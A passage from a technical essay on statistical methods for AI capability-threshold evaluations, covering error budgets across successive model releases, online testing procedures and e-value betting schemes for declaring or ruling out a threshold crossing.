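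The second premise fails when a developer revises its thresholds, as Anthropic has done several times. An old declaration still holds if the new wording is easier to satisfy, but not if it is harder. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when the main endpoint changes during a trial. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* compares tests for cases where the reason for the change comes from outside the trial. In its simulations, a naive test had an error rate of up to 6.0%, while a corrected test stayed close to 2.5%.

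The third premise is the hardest to check. Evaluators replace old tasks that have become too easy, and the new ones may differ in more than length. If they keep the old tasks, solutions may have leaked into the new model's training data. Suppose a model would succeed on 50% of fresh 8-hour tasks but has seen enough solutions to succeed on 60% of the old ones. The leak raises its chance of completing at least 15 of 20 tasks from 2.1% to 12.6%. A predecessor could have opened the gate in the same way, and the error would then carry over to its successors.

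### A budget for each release or for all of them

Even when all the premises hold, an open gate protects only the declarations that evaluators have already made. They still have to retest the 24-hour threshold on every new model. If ten models in a row are right at that threshold and each test is independent and runs at 0.05, the chance of at least one false declaration is 40%. If the tests are dependent in the worst possible way, it could reach 50%.

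Forty percent is far too high for models that improve quickly. Suppose five successive models have true horizons of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours, and evaluators test each with a single estimate that has a standard error of 0.4. The 20-hour model has the highest chance of a false declaration, 1.8%, because it is just short of the 24-hour threshold. The chance of at least one false declaration across all five models is only about 2%, compared with 23% for five models exactly at the threshold. Errors accumulate fastest when a developer releases many similar models just below the same threshold.

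A developer that wants a guarantee covering all its releases can divide a lifetime error budget of 0.05 among them in advance and run each model's whole ladder at that model's share. If it knows there will be ten releases, each can have 0.005. If it does not know the number, it can use a sequence of shares that never adds up to more than 0.05, such as 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, halving each time. It can also give release number *k* a share of 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)), which shrinks more slowly in the long run.

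The table shows how many tasks evaluators need at each step for 80% power against a model that succeeds on 70% of them. With a budget of 0.05 for every release, the number is always 37.

| Release | Share when halving | Tasks needed | Share under the slower sequence | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 47 | 0.025 | 47 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 57 | 0.0083 | 63 |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 67 | 0.0042 | 73 |
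| 5 | 0.0016 | 87 | 0.0017 | 86 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 137 | 0.00045 | 105 |

If the error budget is halved at each release, each test needs about ten more tasks than the last. That may be practical for 8-hour tasks but not for 160-hour ones. If the evaluators keep to 20 tasks, the tenth model has to complete at least 19 of them, and a model that succeeds on 70% of such tasks will do that less than 1% of the time.

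In a rule-in policy, a lifetime budget therefore makes crossings harder to detect with each release, just as they become more likely. A per-release budget makes more sense there, because the developer can reverse a false alarm and each declaration leads to a separate decision about one model.

The case for a lifetime budget is much stronger for rule-out tests. If a developer tests ten dangerous models and each has an independent 5% chance of being falsely cleared, there is about a 40% chance that the developer releases at least one without adequate safeguards, and one may be enough for a disaster. As the budget shrinks, evaluators need stronger evidence to clear a model, so they err on the side of caution. However, a developer with a long history has to meet a stricter standard than a new developer for an identical model. A regulator could avoid that by setting an annual budget and dividing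 it among all the models developers submit.

### Budgets that grow back

Online procedures are designed for tests that arrive one at a time, when the total number is unknown, and they set each test's level using only earlier results. In 2021, Jinjin Tian and Aaditya Ramdas published online methods that control the familywise error rate, including a version of the fallback procedure. Each test has a share from a sequence like those in the table, and if the test rejects its hypothesis, its share moves to later tests. The benefit is limited on a ladder, because the model's share stays at the threshold where testing stopped.

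Other online procedures give a weaker guarantee in return for more power. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, the tester starts with a small amount of "wealth", loses some with each test that fails to reject its null, and gains more with each rejection. A developer that keeps making declarations can therefore go on testing without running out. The procedure limits the expected number of false rejections relative to the expected total number of rejections, so it permits more false rejections as that total grows.

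That might be acceptable for alarms, where one false declaration among 20 would do little harm. It is a poor standard for clearances, because 19 safe releases don't justify accepting a higher chance of clearing a dangerous twentieth model.

### Betting against the null

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null is true. It can be thought of as the result of a bet. Evaluators start with $1 and bet against the null at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if it were true. If they end up with $20, the e-value is 20. When the null is true, the chance of ending up with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would bring the average above $1. Rejecting the null when the e-value is 20 or more is therefore a valid test at the 0.05 level.

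The guarantee also holds if evaluators check their winnings after every task. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts with $1 and makes a series of such bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Evaluators can therefore stop when they like, or run more tasks because a result looks promising, without deciding in advance when to check the results.

Suppose the null is that a model succeeds on at most half of all 8-hour tasks. The evaluators multiply their money by 1.4 after each success and by 0.6 after each failure. If the chance of success is one half, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. After 15 successes in 20 tasks, they have 1.4^15 × 0.6^5, or about $12.10. That is not enough to reject the null, although the ordinary 20-task test would have rejected it. But they can keep testing, and two more successes bring them to about $23.70, so they declare the threshold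 crossed.

For a model that succeeds on 70% of the tasks, this takes a little under 40 tasks on average. The bet works less well for a model that succeeds on 55%. That model has crossed the threshold, but the evaluators lose more from its failures than they gain from its successes, so they will usually lose most of their money. Smaller bets would eventually detect it but would take longer to detect a stronger model.

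E-values also avoid the problem at the second threshold. Evaluators can keep a separate account for each threshold and declare the thresholds in order, each once its account has reached $20. It does not matter when the first threshold is declared, because each account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 if its null hypothesis is true. This satisfies Bartroff and Song's condition for testing in order.

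Evaluators could even carry the money from one model to the next. If each model is at least as capable as the last, then whenever a new model is below 24 hours, all its predecessors were too. The bets on all of them were therefore fair or worse, so the chance of ever reaching $20 while the current model is still below the threshold is at most 5%. This limit covers all releases without shrinking the error budget at each one.

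This plan can fail if early models are weak. A predecessor that completed 6 of 20 tasks would leave less than one cent of the original dollar. Evaluators could protect later models by reserving part of the dollar for each future release, but then the budget shrinks with each release again. If they halve the reserve each time, the tenth model's test starts with about a tenth of a cent, which has to grow by a factor of 20,480. A model that succeeds on 70% of the tasks would need about 120 tasks on average to reach that.
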